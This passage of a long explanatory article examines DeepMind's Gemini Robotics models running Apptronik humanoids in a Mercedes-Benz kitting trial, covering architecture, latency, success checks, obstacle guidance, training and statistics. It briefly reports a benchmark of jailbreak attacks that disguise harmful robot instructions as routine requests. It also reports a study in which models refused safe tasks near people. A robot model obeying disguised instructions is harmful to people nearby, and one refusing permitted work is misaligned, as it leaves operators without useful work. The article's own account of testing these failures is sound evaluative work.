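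Even then, a carmaker won't have everything it needs, because Part 1 concerns the robot and ISO plans to cover its integration into a workplace in a separate Part 2. Decisions about the distance between a legged robot and the nearest worker, or the choice of a support frame, are largely about integration.

The position depends heavily on what is under the robot's torso:

| Base | If the power fails | Main safety standards |
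|---|---|---|
| Fixed mount | The body stays up and brakes hold the arms | ISO 10218 |
| Wheels, stable without power | The robot stays upright but still has to brake | ISO 10218 for the arms; ISO 3691-4 for travel if it counts as an industrial truck |
| Legs, or wheels that need active balancing | The robot may fall | ISO 10218 in part; ISO 25785-1 is still a draft |

ISO is preparing another standard for wheeled machines other than trucks, but it excludes balancing robots. Until these projects are complete, Mercedes-Benz can use a legged Apollo 2, but Mercedes-Benz and Apptronik have to build much of the safety case themselves, one hazard at a time. A stable wheeled base would spare them most of the work on falls.

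## How the two Gemini models control the robot

In the Mercedes-Benz trial, the ER model tracked the workflow and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Neither EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) nor 凤凰网 explains how the two models exchanged information. DeepMind has published more about the versions it released in 2025, which are the best guide to how the factory system probably worked.

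DeepMind's technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) calls the ER model the orchestrator and the VLA the action model. For each step, the orchestrator sends the VLA a short instruction in ordinary language. In the report's example, someone asks a robot to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. The orchestrator checks the itinerary and the weather forecast, then instructs the VLA to pack the rain jacket. The VLA splits that instruction into segments that each take a few seconds to carry out.

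An ER model cannot move the robot by itself. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), lists text, images, video and audio as inputs, but only text as output. That text can be an instruction for the VLA or a call to other software. The VLA only has to carry out the instruction it has just received, so it doesn't need the day's production plan.

### Why use two models?

A VLA can do some planning without an orchestrator. To measure how much an orchestrator adds, DeepMind tested the VLA with and without one on eight long tasks, such as sorting rubbish by local rules and putting blocks in a drawer in nine steps. Progress scores, which give credit for partly finished tasks, were at most 44% for the VLA alone and often close to 80% with ER 1.5 as orchestrator. DeepMind attributes the gap partly to the VLA being a smaller model optimised for producing movements.

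DeepMind also replaced ER 1.5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model without the extra training in physical reasoning, and sorted the failures by cause:

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as orchestrator | ER 1.5 as orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA failed to carry out the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

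Most of the improvement came from better planning, which may matter less in kitting. The production list already sets which bracket comes next, so the orchestrator has little to plan unless something goes wrong. Errors in checking and movement remain, and with ER 1.5 they made up 13 of the 22 percentage points. DeepMind ran the eight tasks on two-armed research robots, not Apollo, so the table shows where such a system can fail but not how often it failed in the plants.

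For ER 2, Google also tested the orchestrator with a person controlling the robot remotely in place of the VLA. This helps separate the orchestrator's errors from the VLA's. If the robot still puts a bracket in the wrong slot when a skilled operator follows every instruction, the orchestrator caused the error. Apptronik and DeepMind could use the same method to find out what caused the 4% of failures in the factory.

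### The versions of the models

DeepMind updates the two models separately, so their version numbers do not always match.

| Release | Models | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Gemini Robotics and Gemini Robotics-ER | First VLA and ER model in the family |
| September 2025 | Gemini Robotics 1.5 and ER 1.5 | One VLA for several robots, including Apollo, with intermediate steps in words |
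| April 2026 | ER 1.6 | Update of the ER model |
| July 2026 | Gemini Robotics 2, ER 2 and On-Device 2 | Control of a whole humanoid; progress tracking on continuous video |
| November 2026 | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | New VLA, which DeepMind used in the Mercedes-Benz trial |

The ER model in the trial was most likely ER 2, but no account of the trial gives the version number. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes* reported in July that ER 2 replaced ER 1.6. According to EconoTimes, DeepMind still used ER 2 as the earlier model in a safety comparison in November, which suggests that DeepMind had not released a newer ER model by then. The partners could still have begun with ER 1.6 or used an unreleased version. ER 2's published scores are relevant to the factory trial only if the trial used ER 2.

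### One bracket through the loop

Suppose the next empty slot needs bracket A1, the left-hand-drive cable bracket from the earlier example. The steps below follow DeepMind's descriptions of versions 1.5 and 2, and applying them to the Mercedes-Benz line is an inference.

The orchestrator first needs the camera images and the production order. ER 2 can call functions that a developer defines, so an engineer could give it one that requests the next part number from the plant's software and records which slots are full. Parada describes ER 2's tasks as lasting several minutes, whereas a factory shift lasts about eight hours. Keeping the record outside the model would be safer than relying on the model's working memory for hundreds of earlier picks, and the record would survive a restart.

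The orchestrator then sends the VLA an instruction such as "take one A1 bracket from the left bin and put it in slot 4". If the instruction covers the whole tray, the two models exchange fewer messages and the work may go faster, but the orchestrator has fewer natural points to catch a mistake. *LEASH* (2026), a study of safety in robots controlled by general AI models, found that long VLA skills sped the robots up but were harder to supervise. One bracket per instruction seems sensible for kitting, since each pick has a clear result to check.

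The VLA receives the instruction, the current camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. It outputs a short sequence of movements, such as the start of a reach towards the bin. As the arm carries these out, the VLA uses new images to produce the next sequence. It repeats this many times before the bracket reaches the tray, correcting the movement several times a second. The orchestrator runs in a slower loop, moving from one step of the task to the next.

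Both loops can respond to a failure. The 1.5 report shows an Apollo packing objects into a bag when a water bottle slips out of its right hand and lands near its left. The VLA's next intermediate step is to pick up the bottle with the left hand, without a new instruction from an orchestrator. If a bracket slips back into the bin, the VLA can probably recover the same way. If the bracket is in the wrong slot and the VLA has already finished the step, the orchestrator has to detect the error and send a new instruction.

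After each step, the orchestrator checks the result and either repeats the instruction or moves on to the next part. It can also request help from a person. According to Parada, ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark DeepMind introduced in July, partly measures whether a model requests help when it is uncertain. Each request is an intervention that takes a worker's time, but it is much better than a confident guess between two mirror-image brackets.

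Google says the orchestrator, ER 2, plans the next step while the robot is still moving, which avoids "stop-and-think" pauses. In kitting, it could look up the next part number while the arm finishes placing the current part. It still has to wait for the final check before it sends the next instruction, because a dropped bracket could otherwise shift every later part by one slot.

### From images and words to movement

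Engineers call the part of a system that selects movements a policy. A VLA's policy can be written as

π(A | I, s, ℓ), with A = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ).

Here I stands for the camera images, s for the robot's joint positions and ℓ for the instruction. Each a is one action, a list of numbers such as a target position for every joint. The policy outputs n actions at once, and the whole sequence, A, is called an action chunk. If each robot used two SharpaWave hands with 22 degrees of freedom each, a chunk of 50 actions would contain 50 × 44 = 2,200 numbers for the fingers alone.

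π stands for a probability distribution because the same situation often allows several good movements. If one bracket lies behind another, the hand can reach it by going around the front bracket on the left or the right. A model that learned the average of the two routes would drive the hand into the front bracket. A policy that samples from a distribution can pick one route and keep to it.

Many recent VLAs generate chunks by flow matching. This method starts with a chunk of random numbers, which would make the arm twitch if the robot carried it out. A neural network calculates how to change all the numbers so that they look more like a sensible movement for the current images and instruction. After several corrections, the chunk has become a smooth reach. Diffusion, a related method, also starts from random numbers and removes the noise in steps. DeepMind's public descriptions of the Gemini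 VLAs don't specify whether they use either method.

Producing actions in chunks helps with delay, because large models are slow compared with a moving arm. DeepMind's first technical report on the family, *Gemini Robotics* (2025), describes a vision-language-action (VLA) model with two parts. A large backbone in a data centre interpreted the images and the instruction, and a smaller decoder on the robot's own computer produced the actions. DeepMind cut the backbone's response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds. Going from camera image to action chunk took about 250 milliseconds in total.

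If the model produced one action at a time, the robot would get only four new actions a second. At a hand speed of half a metre per second, the hand would travel 12.5 centimetres between them. The 2025 system instead controlled the robot at an effective 50 actions a second, or one every 20 milliseconds. During the 250 milliseconds the model needs for its next answer, the robot uses up

0.25 × 50 = 12.5 actions,

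so a chunk has to contain at least 13 for the arm to keep moving. Longer chunks leave a reserve in case an answer arrives late.

The disadvantage is that the last actions in a chunk depend on an old image. If a chunk covers one second and the robot carries out all of it, its last action uses an image about 1.25 seconds old, including the calculation time. A bracket that slips out of the fingers falls 80 centimetres in 0.4 seconds, so the arm could carry an empty hand most of the way to the tray. To avoid this, the robot can carry out only the first part of each chunk and replace the rest as soon as a new one arrives. If the model calculates continuously, the robot then never acts on an image much more than half a second old.

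These times are from the 2025 model, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 may be faster. It is unclear whether part of it ran in a data centre during the trial. If it did, the plants needed a reliable network connection and a safe way to handle losing it, because the robot would run out of actions within moments. DeepMind's smaller On-Device models don't need a connection because they run entirely on the robot. Google DeepMind (2026) describes them as competitive with the larger VLAs on tasks like those in their training data. The work at a bracket station, which is the same every day, might eventually be close enough to that data for an On-Device model, but the reports on the trial name the full Gemini Robotics 2.5.

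Gemini Robotics 1.5 could also write short notes to itself before acting, which DeepMind calls thinking. *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) describes notes at several levels for sorting laundry by colour. One states that white clothes belong in the white bin, the next names the red sweater as the item to pick up, and another describes moving the sweater closer so that it is easier to grasp. The 1.5 report found that writing these notes improved progress on tasks with several steps. The model uses its language training to turn a broad instruction into a narrow one, which is easier to turn into movement.

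Such notes would help engineers in a plant find the cause of a failure. If the note reads "pick up A1" but the hand goes to the A2 bin, the model probably set the right goal and moved to the wrong place. If it reads "pick up A2", the error happened earlier. But the notes take time to produce, and they may add less in kitting than in sorting laundry because an instruction to pick up a single bracket is already narrow. It is unknown whether DeepMind used them in the trial.

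### How the system detects success

Success detection means deciding from images whether the robot has completed a step. In DeepMind's tests of ER 1.5, the model received a task in words and one or more camera views and had to answer success or failure. In one DeepMind example, a robot has to move a packet of biscuits from a basket to a place on a shelf beside a blue bowl, and no single camera shows enough to tell whether it has succeeded. In kitting, the robot's hand can hide the slot until it moves away.

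Speed matters as well as accuracy. DeepMind tested ER 1.5 on recordings played at five images a second and counted the delay before each answer. Each answer applied until the next one arrived, even if the scene had changed. If a model takes one second to respond, its answer describes a scene five images old. The 1.5 report notes that such delays make many models hard to use in real time.

Google published two kinds of figure for how well ER 2 tracks a task. In the first test, the model had to place each video frame in one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100% complete. It was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and Google reports that earlier versions and competing models scored lower. A frame at 59% progress counts as an error if the model places it in the 60–80% band, so the score cannot be converted into a rate of undetected mistakes in kitting.

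In the second test, the model had to find the moment when an important event happens, such as when a cup is full enough to stop pouring. ER 2 reached 91.3% accuracy, and its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. A robot that carries out 50 actions a second would complete 48 in that time. Recognising a correctly placed bracket a second late only delays the work by a second, but recognising it a second early could lead the orchestrator to send the next instruction while the bracket is still in the hand. A short pause before the final check would remove much of this risk.

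A missed failure leaves a wrong or empty slot in a finished tray, whereas a detected one only costs another attempt. The effect is easy to calculate if the robot keeps trying until the check accepts the result. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, m the share of failures that the check misses and f the share of successes that it wrongly rejects. The share of slots that end up wrong is then

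(1 − p)m / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)m].

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the quantities interact:

| Attempts that succeed | Failures missed | False alarms | Wrong slots in the end | Average attempts per slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 5% | 1.2% | 1.16 |
| 90% | 50% | 5% | 5.5% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 10% | 20% | 1.4% | 1.37 |
| 80% | 2% | 5% | 0.5% | 1.31 |

If the check misses half of the failures instead of a tenth, the final result is almost five times worse. The robot even looks slightly faster, because it repeats fewer attempts. Four times as many false alarms barely affect the trays, but the robot needs about a fifth more attempts. The robot in the last row is the clumsiest of the four but delivers the best trays because its check is so reliable.

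The calculation is optimistic in assuming that the check is equally likely to catch every kind of failure. The VLA and the orchestrator both build on Gemini and view the same scene, possibly through the same cameras. If glare hides the one hole that distinguishes A1 from A2, the VLA may pick the wrong bracket and the orchestrator may accept it for the same reason. The robot would then not try again, because the orchestrator detected no error.

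### Steering away from obstacles and people

When ER 2, the orchestrator, detects in the video that a person is too close to a humanoid, it calls a function to stop the robot, just as it would call the VLA. Google says ER 2 resumes the work by itself once the area is clear. DeepMind's layered approach also includes simpler systems on the robot itself, such as collision avoidance, which the AI model can trigger.

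Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the stop feature as ongoing research, not a guaranteed safety-rated system, and the company does not present it as a replacement for a plant's physical protections. The ER 2 model card tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury.

Delay is one reason for keeping separate protections. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) presents a benchmark for language models that direct humanoids near people. The robot may use at most 30% of its top speed when a person is within one metre, and it must not move when the person is within half a metre. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second crosses from the first limit to the second in about 0.3 seconds. Another rule requires the robot to stop after a camera disconnects. The benchmark allows 500 milliseconds for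 that message to reach a cloud model and return, whereas a fixed monitoring program would react at once.

A model can also be too cautious. *LEASH* tested general models on a physical robot with two tasks near a person: moving a cleaver around a hand and handing over a small knife. Four leading models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, never completed either task safely. In many attempts the robot did not begin the movement, though the models were less cautious in simulation. These tasks are more dangerous than sorting brackets, but a kitting robot would also be of little use if it stopped whenever a worker walked past.

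A robot doesn't need to stop for an obstacle if its arm can go around it. Parada lists safety among the improvements in Gemini Robotics 2.5, and one way to make a VLA safer without retraining it is to adjust each action chunk as the model generates it. Engineers call this inference-time guidance. Several published versions for other models show how it works, but DeepMind's method may differ.

*Zero-Shot Reactive Obstacle Avoidance for Generative Robot Policies* (2026) describes a method called NUDGE. The computer uses depth measurements to map the distance from any point in the workspace to the nearest surface. As the VLA refines a random chunk into a movement, the computer calculates where that movement would take the robot. If the path comes too close to a surface, the computer changes the chunk slightly to increase the distance. It repeats this during the refinement, so the VLA can adapt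 the rest of the movement to the detour.

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) instead looks for the smallest correction that makes the whole predicted path safe. For a correction δ, a required distance r and the predicted hand positions x₀, x₁, …, xₙ, this amounts to

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to distance(xⱼ) ≥ r for every j.

If the original path stays at least r from obstacles, δ is zero and the VLA's movement doesn't change. If the hand would pass three centimetres from the edge of a shelf and r is five centimetres, the computer bends the path by about two centimetres. The study used this method with π0.5, a VLA that generates its chunks by flow matching.

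The correction has to cover the whole chunk. If only the twentieth of 50 actions brings the hand too close to the shelf and the computer changes just that action, the hand jerks sideways for 20 milliseconds and then back. *Horizon-Coupled Obstacle Guidance for Relative-Action Diffusion Policies* (2026) therefore spreads the correction over the planned actions, so that the hand starts to turn away earlier. It checks only one point on the robot's hand or gripper for collisions. On a humanoid, this check would miss an elbow hitting a rack while the hand is safely inside a bin.

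Bin picking is difficult for any such method because the robot has to touch some of the things around it. If the computer treats every surface as an obstacle and keeps five centimetres away, the hand can never reach a bracket. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) deals with part of this problem by using the VLA's attention, a measure of which parts of an image influence its output, to identify the object the robot is meant to handle. The safety filter can then exempt that object. The filter also updates its limits during the movement, because people and objects can move. A kitting station would also need different margins for different obstacles, with almost none for neighbouring brackets, a small one for the wall of the bin and a large one for a worker's arm.

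Guidance also cannot account for an obstacle that the cameras miss. Reflections from bare metal, which also make brackets hard to grasp, can leave a hole in the distance map, and the computer would then treat that space as free. Collision rates from the plants with guidance on and off would be the best evidence of how much it helps on a real line, but neither EconoTimes nor 凤凰网 reports them.

A robot can also cause harm by following an instruction that someone has disguised as a routine request. DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open-source benchmark for such attacks, alongside Gemini Robotics 2.5. The 99.5% resistance DeepMind reported was for Gemini 4 Argon, not for the model that moved the robots.

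## Training the robot for the factory

Gemini Robotics 2.5 is a general model, so before the trial it had to learn a particular set of brackets, bins and containers. Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said its performance improved markedly after only a few weeks of post-training, according to *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. The article gives no details of the training, but DeepMind's publications on related models explain how such training works and how much data it can take.

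### From demonstrations to a trained model

DeepMind's 2025 technical report, *Gemini Robotics*, describes post-training on a separate dataset from the one used for general training. This step can adapt the VLA to a new robot or specialise it in a task such as sorting brackets.

A team would typically start with a practice station that has the same brackets, bins and containers as the plant. A person then teleoperates the robot through the job many times to record demonstrations.

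The computer then adjusts the VLA so that it becomes more likely to produce the operator's movement in the same situation. With the policy π from the previous section, the simplest version of this training minimises the loss

L = −Σ log π(A | I, s, ℓ),

where the sum covers every moment in the demonstrations. If the policy gives the operator's movement a probability of 0.1, that moment adds 2.3 to the loss. At a probability of 0.5 it adds only 0.7. Models that generate movements by flow matching use a different formula for the same purpose.

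Google DeepMind (2025) advertised that developers could adapt its first On-Device model with as few as 50 to 100 demonstrations. Parada says that fitting On-Device 2 to a new two-armed robot typically takes fewer than 200. If one bracket takes 20 seconds, 200 demonstrations last 67 minutes. Unless the team collected far more, it probably spent most of the few weeks setting up the station, testing and correcting failures.

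More data helps, and so does a better starting model. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), plots success against hours of data per task on two robots that were new to the model. As the hours increased, success rose from 24.4% to 75.6% on the Dexmate and from 6.7% to 53.3% on the SO101. In the same tests, the first On-Device model reached only 33.3% on the Dexmate and 6.7% on the SO101.

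The best of these results is 20 percentage points below the factory figure. Apollo had an advantage over both machines because DeepMind had already trained its larger models to control Apollo by version 1.5. The model card also lists controlling robots with many degrees of freedom as a weakness of On-Device 2, so it is a doubtful substitute for the full model on an Apollo with five-fingered hands.

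Skilled operators make few mistakes, so a robot that learns by copying their demonstrations sees few examples of how to recover from one. If the robot's hand arrives a centimetre too far to the left, the camera image differs slightly from the training images. The next movement may then be slightly worse, and the errors can grow until the hand misses the bracket.

Developers run the trained model, sort its failures by cause and record new demonstrations that begin where the model went wrong. For example, an operator might start with the robot's hand pressed against the wall of a bin and show how to back out. The CLIFT research project used failures this way to retrain a Gemini Robotics On-Device model and reported near-perfect performance on several precise tasks after two rounds.

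Each round takes longer as the robot improves, because failures become rarer. At 80% success, a team needs about 500 attempts to collect 100 failures, which takes just under three hours at 20 seconds per attempt. At 96%, it needs 2,500 attempts and almost 14 hours. If one kind of tangle causes one failure in 20, the team sees it only five times in those 14 hours.

### Robot Park

Apptronik collects large amounts of this data at Robot Park, its site in Austin. Abdullahi says the site is 90,000 square feet (about 8,400 square metres).

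A site of this size can produce many recordings. In a hypothetical example, 20 robots each collecting five usable hours a day, at 30 seconds per demonstration, would record 12,000 demonstrations daily. But variety matters more than the total. Twelve thousand recordings of one bracket under the same lamp would probably teach a model less about factory work than a few hundred with different parts, bins and lighting.

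Apptronik and DeepMind have said little about how the data get from Austin into a Gemini model. The On-Device 2 model card suggests that DeepMind needs images, text, and data on the robot's sensors and actions. DeepMind removes duplicates and filters the material for safety and quality. Recordings from Robot Park presumably contain the same kinds of data and go through similar processing.

DeepMind could use the recordings in general training for its next VLA, or keep them for post-training on a particular Apollo job. Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots also have access to DeepMind's models, so adding Apptronik's data to the general model could help its competitors' robots as well as its own. Apptronik would benefit from its competitors' data in the same way.

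In *Apptronik CEO on Apollo 3, Robot Park, and Google DeepMind*, the technology journalist Koetsier quotes Cardenas as saying that the next version of Apollo "will really be the product". Apptronik therefore needs its Apollo 2 data to remain useful for a different robot. Movements recorded on Apollo 2 will not exactly fit a body with different joints. DeepMind's motion transfer technique addresses this problem by letting a model apply what it learned on one robot to another. Parada credits it with helping On-Device 2 adapt to robots of very different shapes. Adapting to Apollo 3 should be easier if it resembles Apollo 2.

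It is unclear whether Robot Park contributed to the 96%. Gasgoo, 宋 and 智东西 do not mention the site in their accounts of the trial. Operators could have recorded the bracket demonstrations there, in DeepMind's laboratories or in the plants.

### Simulated practice and failure analysis with Argon

DeepMind used Gemini 4 Argon, Google's most advanced general model, to reduce its dependence on real recordings. Google released Argon in late September, about six weeks before Gemini Robotics 2.5, according to *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model* (Dotson, 2026). DeepMind could presumably use Argon internally before its release.

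Argon's first role was to generate practice material. According to 智东西, Argon used images of real scenes to build digital twins (realistic computer models of particular places) and produced thousands of variations for simulated practice. DeepMind combined this material with real demonstrations to help robots adapt faster to unfamiliar scenes and objects.

For a bracket station, a digital twin could contain the bins, the tray and accurate models of the parts. The simulator could drop the brackets into the bin in a new arrangement each time, then change the lighting, move a camera slightly or leave only three parts at the bottom. It could check every result automatically because it records the exact position of each object. A person would need days to set up as many variations with a real bin.

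MuJoCo, a simulator that DeepMind offers developers for testing its On-Device models, calculates how objects move and touch. Hooked sheet metal is hard to simulate because small differences in friction or shape determine whether two brackets separate. If the simulated brackets separate more easily than real ones, the robot may learn a movement that lifts both at once in the factory. A simulated camera may also produce a clean image where glare would leave a hole in the real one. The robot therefore still needs real demonstrations and tests.

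DeepMind also used Argon to analyse videos of failed attempts and suggest what had gone wrong. DeepMind then tested possible improvements in simulation and on real robots. Analysing the videos this way could save engineers a lot of time, because otherwise someone has to watch each one and decide whether the grip was weak, the camera view was blocked or the robot had chosen the wrong part.

A convincing explanation based on video can still be wrong, because different failures can look the same on camera. A bracket may slip because it is oily or because the fingers hold it too far from its centre. The engineers can test a more central grip to help tell these causes apart. If it doesn't reduce the number of drops, they can look for another cause.

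智东西 does not report how often Argon identified the right cause or how much the simulated practice improved success. DeepMind could measure that improvement by training two copies of the VLA on the same real demonstrations, adding the simulated data to only one, and testing both on the same robot. Gasgoo and 智东西 describe Argon's role in developing the model as a whole, so it is unclear whether DeepMind used Argon for the brackets.

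### The move to the production line

Dotson quotes Cardenas describing the trial as "useful work alongside people in real industrial settings". Cardenas claims that post-training brought large gains and that performance dropped only slightly on the real line. Both claims are plausible, but checking them would require several figures, only one of which has been published in full.

| Figure | What it would establish | Published? |
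|---|---|---|
| Success rate before post-training | How much the training added | No |
| Hours of demonstrations and practice | How much work a new job requires | Only "a few weeks" |
| Success rate at the practice station | How much performance fell on the line | No |
| Success rate on the line | The result in the plants | Yes, 96% for both plants together |
| Number of attempts at the station and on the line | Whether a difference could be chance | No |
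| Parts, containers and speed in both settings | Whether the comparison is fair | No |

If the partners counted success the same way in both places, the success rate fell by at most four percentage points, from no more than 100% at the practice station to 96% on the line. A drop that small could still mean a large increase in failures. If the robot failed once in 100 attempts at the practice station and four times in 100 on the line, its failure rate quadrupled.

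A fall from 98% to 96% would double the failure rate. To detect that drop by the usual statistical standards, the partners would need about 1,100 attempts in each place. With 100 attempts in each, chance could easily hide the drop or make it look twice as large. Cardenas may also have meant speed or the number of interventions when he spoke of performance.

The recording location of the demonstrations also affects how to interpret the results. If the team recorded all of them in a laboratory in Texas or California, a small drop in performance at Sindelfingen would be impressive, because the robots would have had to cope with new lighting, new backgrounds and parts straight from the supplier. If operators recorded some at the plants, the training already included the production line. That is a sensible way to prepare a robot, but the results would be weaker evidence of how easily the robots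 could adapt to another factory.

### Laboratory scores of Gemini Robotics 2.5

DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 tasks, and 凤凰网 classifies the results as laboratory data. Besides the 30% to 100% gains in success, the robots worked 20% to 30% faster, so a task that had taken a minute would take 46 to 50 seconds.

Dotson gives 30% to 100% as the success rates themselves, but Gasgoo, 凤凰网 and 智东西 all describe an increase, and 智东西 specifies a relative one. A relative increase of 30% takes a success rate of 50% to 65%, not to 80%. DeepMind also released scores for individual tasks, which 智东西 lists:

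| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a black toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

The overall range of 30% to 100% does not fit these gains if it applies to each task separately. The mug result is a relative increase of 159%, the tongs result is an increase of 1,900%, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The range most likely consists of averages for groups of tasks, with the table showing some of the largest improvements.

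The improvements are relative, so they also put an upper limit on the earlier model's success rate. A success rate can double only if it starts at 50% or below, and it can rise by 30% only if it starts at 77% or below. If every group improved by at least 30%, the earlier model failed in at least 23% of attempts in every group. Large gains from that modest level were possible without near-perfect reliability.

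The seven scores in the table average 70% for the new model and 5% for the old one, a large improvement in little more than three months. The new average is still well below the factory figure, although some of these tasks are much harder than moving a bracket because cloth and ribbon change shape as the robot handles them.

DeepMind also tested the inference-time guidance that steers the robot away from hazards. 智东西 reports that the guidance raised the rate of completing tasks safely by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people. Without the rates before and after, readers cannot tell how many unsafe attempts remained. A 43% increase could take the rate from 60% to 86% or from 20% to 29%.

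### The scores from July

In its July results, the preceding model, Gemini Robotics 2, scored 78.9% on tool kitting with grippers, the laboratory task closest to the factory job. humanoid.guide also lists results for when Apollo 2, fitted with Inspire hands, used its whole body to pick up objects: 76.3% from a shelf, 68.4% from a table and 45.7% from the floor. Bending down to the floor evidently made the task much harder.

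Apollo's scores with the five-fingered SharpaWave hands ranged from 32% to 92%, with 44% for tying a rubbish bag and 40% for closing a zip-lock bag. DeepMind acknowledged that manipulation with several fingers was still challenging. If the robots in the plants used these hands, the bracket job either needed little of their dexterity or benefited greatly from post-training.

All five SharpaWave scores are multiples of 4%, which suggests that DeepMind tried each task 25 times, or a multiple of 25. With 25 attempts, a score of 92% means 23 successes, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 75% to 98%. A score of 32% is consistent with a rate of about 17% to 52%. The difference between easy and hard tasks is clear, but small differences between individual scores could easily be due to chance.

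The dustpan results show why the July and November scores aren't directly comparable. Gemini Robotics 2 scored 32% on a dustpan task in July, but the earlier model in the November comparison scored 0% on sweeping into a dustpan. DeepMind may have changed the robot, the hand, the objects or the definition of success, or it may have trained the July model specifically for its test. The difference between July's 32% and the new model's 52% is therefore a poor measure of progress.

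### Why a narrow job can score higher

A broad test includes many tasks that a model's training barely covered or didn't cover at all, while a kitting station involves the same few parts every day. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* shows that a single model does worse when conditions are less familiar. The model's average progress score, where 1 is a completed task, was 0.83 on familiar tasks, 0.81 when the scene looked different, 0.76 with new instructions, 0.70 on new tasks and 0.54 when the robot needed new movements.

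A simple calculation shows how much the mix of situations matters. Suppose a model succeeds in 97% of familiar situations and 50% of unfamiliar ones. In a broad test where half the situations are unfamiliar, it scores

0.5 × 97% + 0.5 × 50% = 73.5%.

At a station where only 2% are unfamiliar, the same model scores

0.98 × 97% + 0.02 × 50% = 96.1%.

The numbers are invented, but the scores differ by more than 22 percentage points without any improvement in the model itself. Post-training can raise the score further by making more situations familiar and by improving performance in already familiar ones.

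The choice of job has a similar effect. A developer who tests 200 tasks includes some that the robot can barely do, whereas partners planning a factory trial can look for one that suits it. They can also adjust the station by moving a lamp that causes glare or choosing a container with wider slots, as engineers routinely do for conventional robots.

Research on other robots has produced higher scores on narrow tasks. In a project called RL-100, robots learned from human demonstrations and then improved through trial and error. They completed all 1,000 test episodes across eight tasks, and one ran a juice stand in a shopping centre for about seven hours without a failure. The jump from the July scores to 96% is therefore plausible, but it doesn't mean that Gemini Robotics 2.5 would reach 96% on every factory job.

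The interview *Gemini Robotics*, with two DeepMind researchers, similarly reported that the first model in the family was not yet reliable enough for mass deployment, but that extra training on specific tasks helped considerably, sometimes with as few as 100 demonstrations. For a carmaker, the amount of extra training needed is as important as the final score, because brackets change whenever engineers revise a car. Mercedes-Benz could measure it by giving the robots a bracket they had never handled, recording their initial success rate, and counting the hours of demonstrations and practice they needed to get back to 96%.

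## What the 96% success rate means

A success rate is the share of attempts that meet a stated criterion. DeepMind did not publish the criterion for Apollo 2's 96% success rate at kitting, or what it counted as one attempt.

Press accounts differ on what the 96% rate measures. EconoTimes gives it for "pick-and-pack operations", which suggests that moving one bracket from bin to container was one attempt. 凤凰网 applies it to the pilot task as a whole. *Google DeepMind test Gemini Robotics 2.5 in fabrieken van Mercedes-Benz* (2026), from the Dutch technology site WATTBA, reports success in 96% of cases, which could mean brackets, full containers or entire runs.

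DeepMind gave no figures for attempts, duration, interventions or individual plants, and did not say whether the robot could try again after a failure. Abel's article, published two weeks after the launch, does not include these details either. Assumed values can still show how much each missing detail could change the result.

### One bracket or a whole kit?

Suppose the 96% is a rate per bracket, and a failure with one bracket makes a failure with the next no more or less likely. The chance that all k brackets in a kit are right is then

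0.96ᵏ.

If the 96% is instead a rate per kit, the rate per bracket must be higher, at 0.96 to the power of 1/k. The two readings give very different robots:

| Brackets in a kit | Fully correct kits if 96% is per bracket | Rate per bracket if 96% is per kit | Failures per bracket if 96% is per kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 98.6% | 1 in 74 |
| 5 | 82% | 99.2% | 1 in 123 |
| 10 | 66% | 99.6% | 1 in 245 |
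| 20 | 44% | 99.8% | 1 in 490 |

The robot fails once in 25 brackets if the 96% success rate is per bracket, or once in 245 if it is per ten-bracket kit. EconoTimes's wording favours the first reading. For 99% of ten-bracket kits to be right, the robot would need a success rate of 99.9% per bracket, or one failure in about 1,000.

Failures in a factory are rarely independent. Low sun shining into a bin may cause failures for half an hour, and a tangled heap may cause them until someone shakes it loose. If the robot loses its place in the list, it can fill every later slot wrongly. These failures are concentrated in a few kits, so more kits are fully correct than the formula predicts.

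The success rate per kit can also be much lower than the success rate per bracket. If a kit has nine easy brackets that the robot always gets right and one mirror-image bracket that it gets right 60% of the time, the average per bracket is still 96%. But only 60% of the kits are correct, because each failure is in a different kit.

These two patterns set the limits on the share of kits that are correct. In 100 kits of ten brackets, a 4% failure rate means 40 failures. If all 40 are in the same four kits, 96 kits are correct, and if each is in a different kit, 60 are. The 66% in the table is therefore close to the worst case for ten brackets. For kits of 20, the limits are 20% and 96%, so we can tell very little about large kits from the average per bracket unless the test team also records where the failures fell.

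### First attempts, retries and help

WATTBA adds that the robot filled empty places in the sequence by itself. This may only describe the normal job, since every slot starts out empty. It may also mean that the robot went back to fill a slot it had missed, in which case the 96% could include second attempts.

Retries can make a mediocre grasp look good. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the robot notices every failure and it may try once more, the final success rate is

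1 − (1 − p)².

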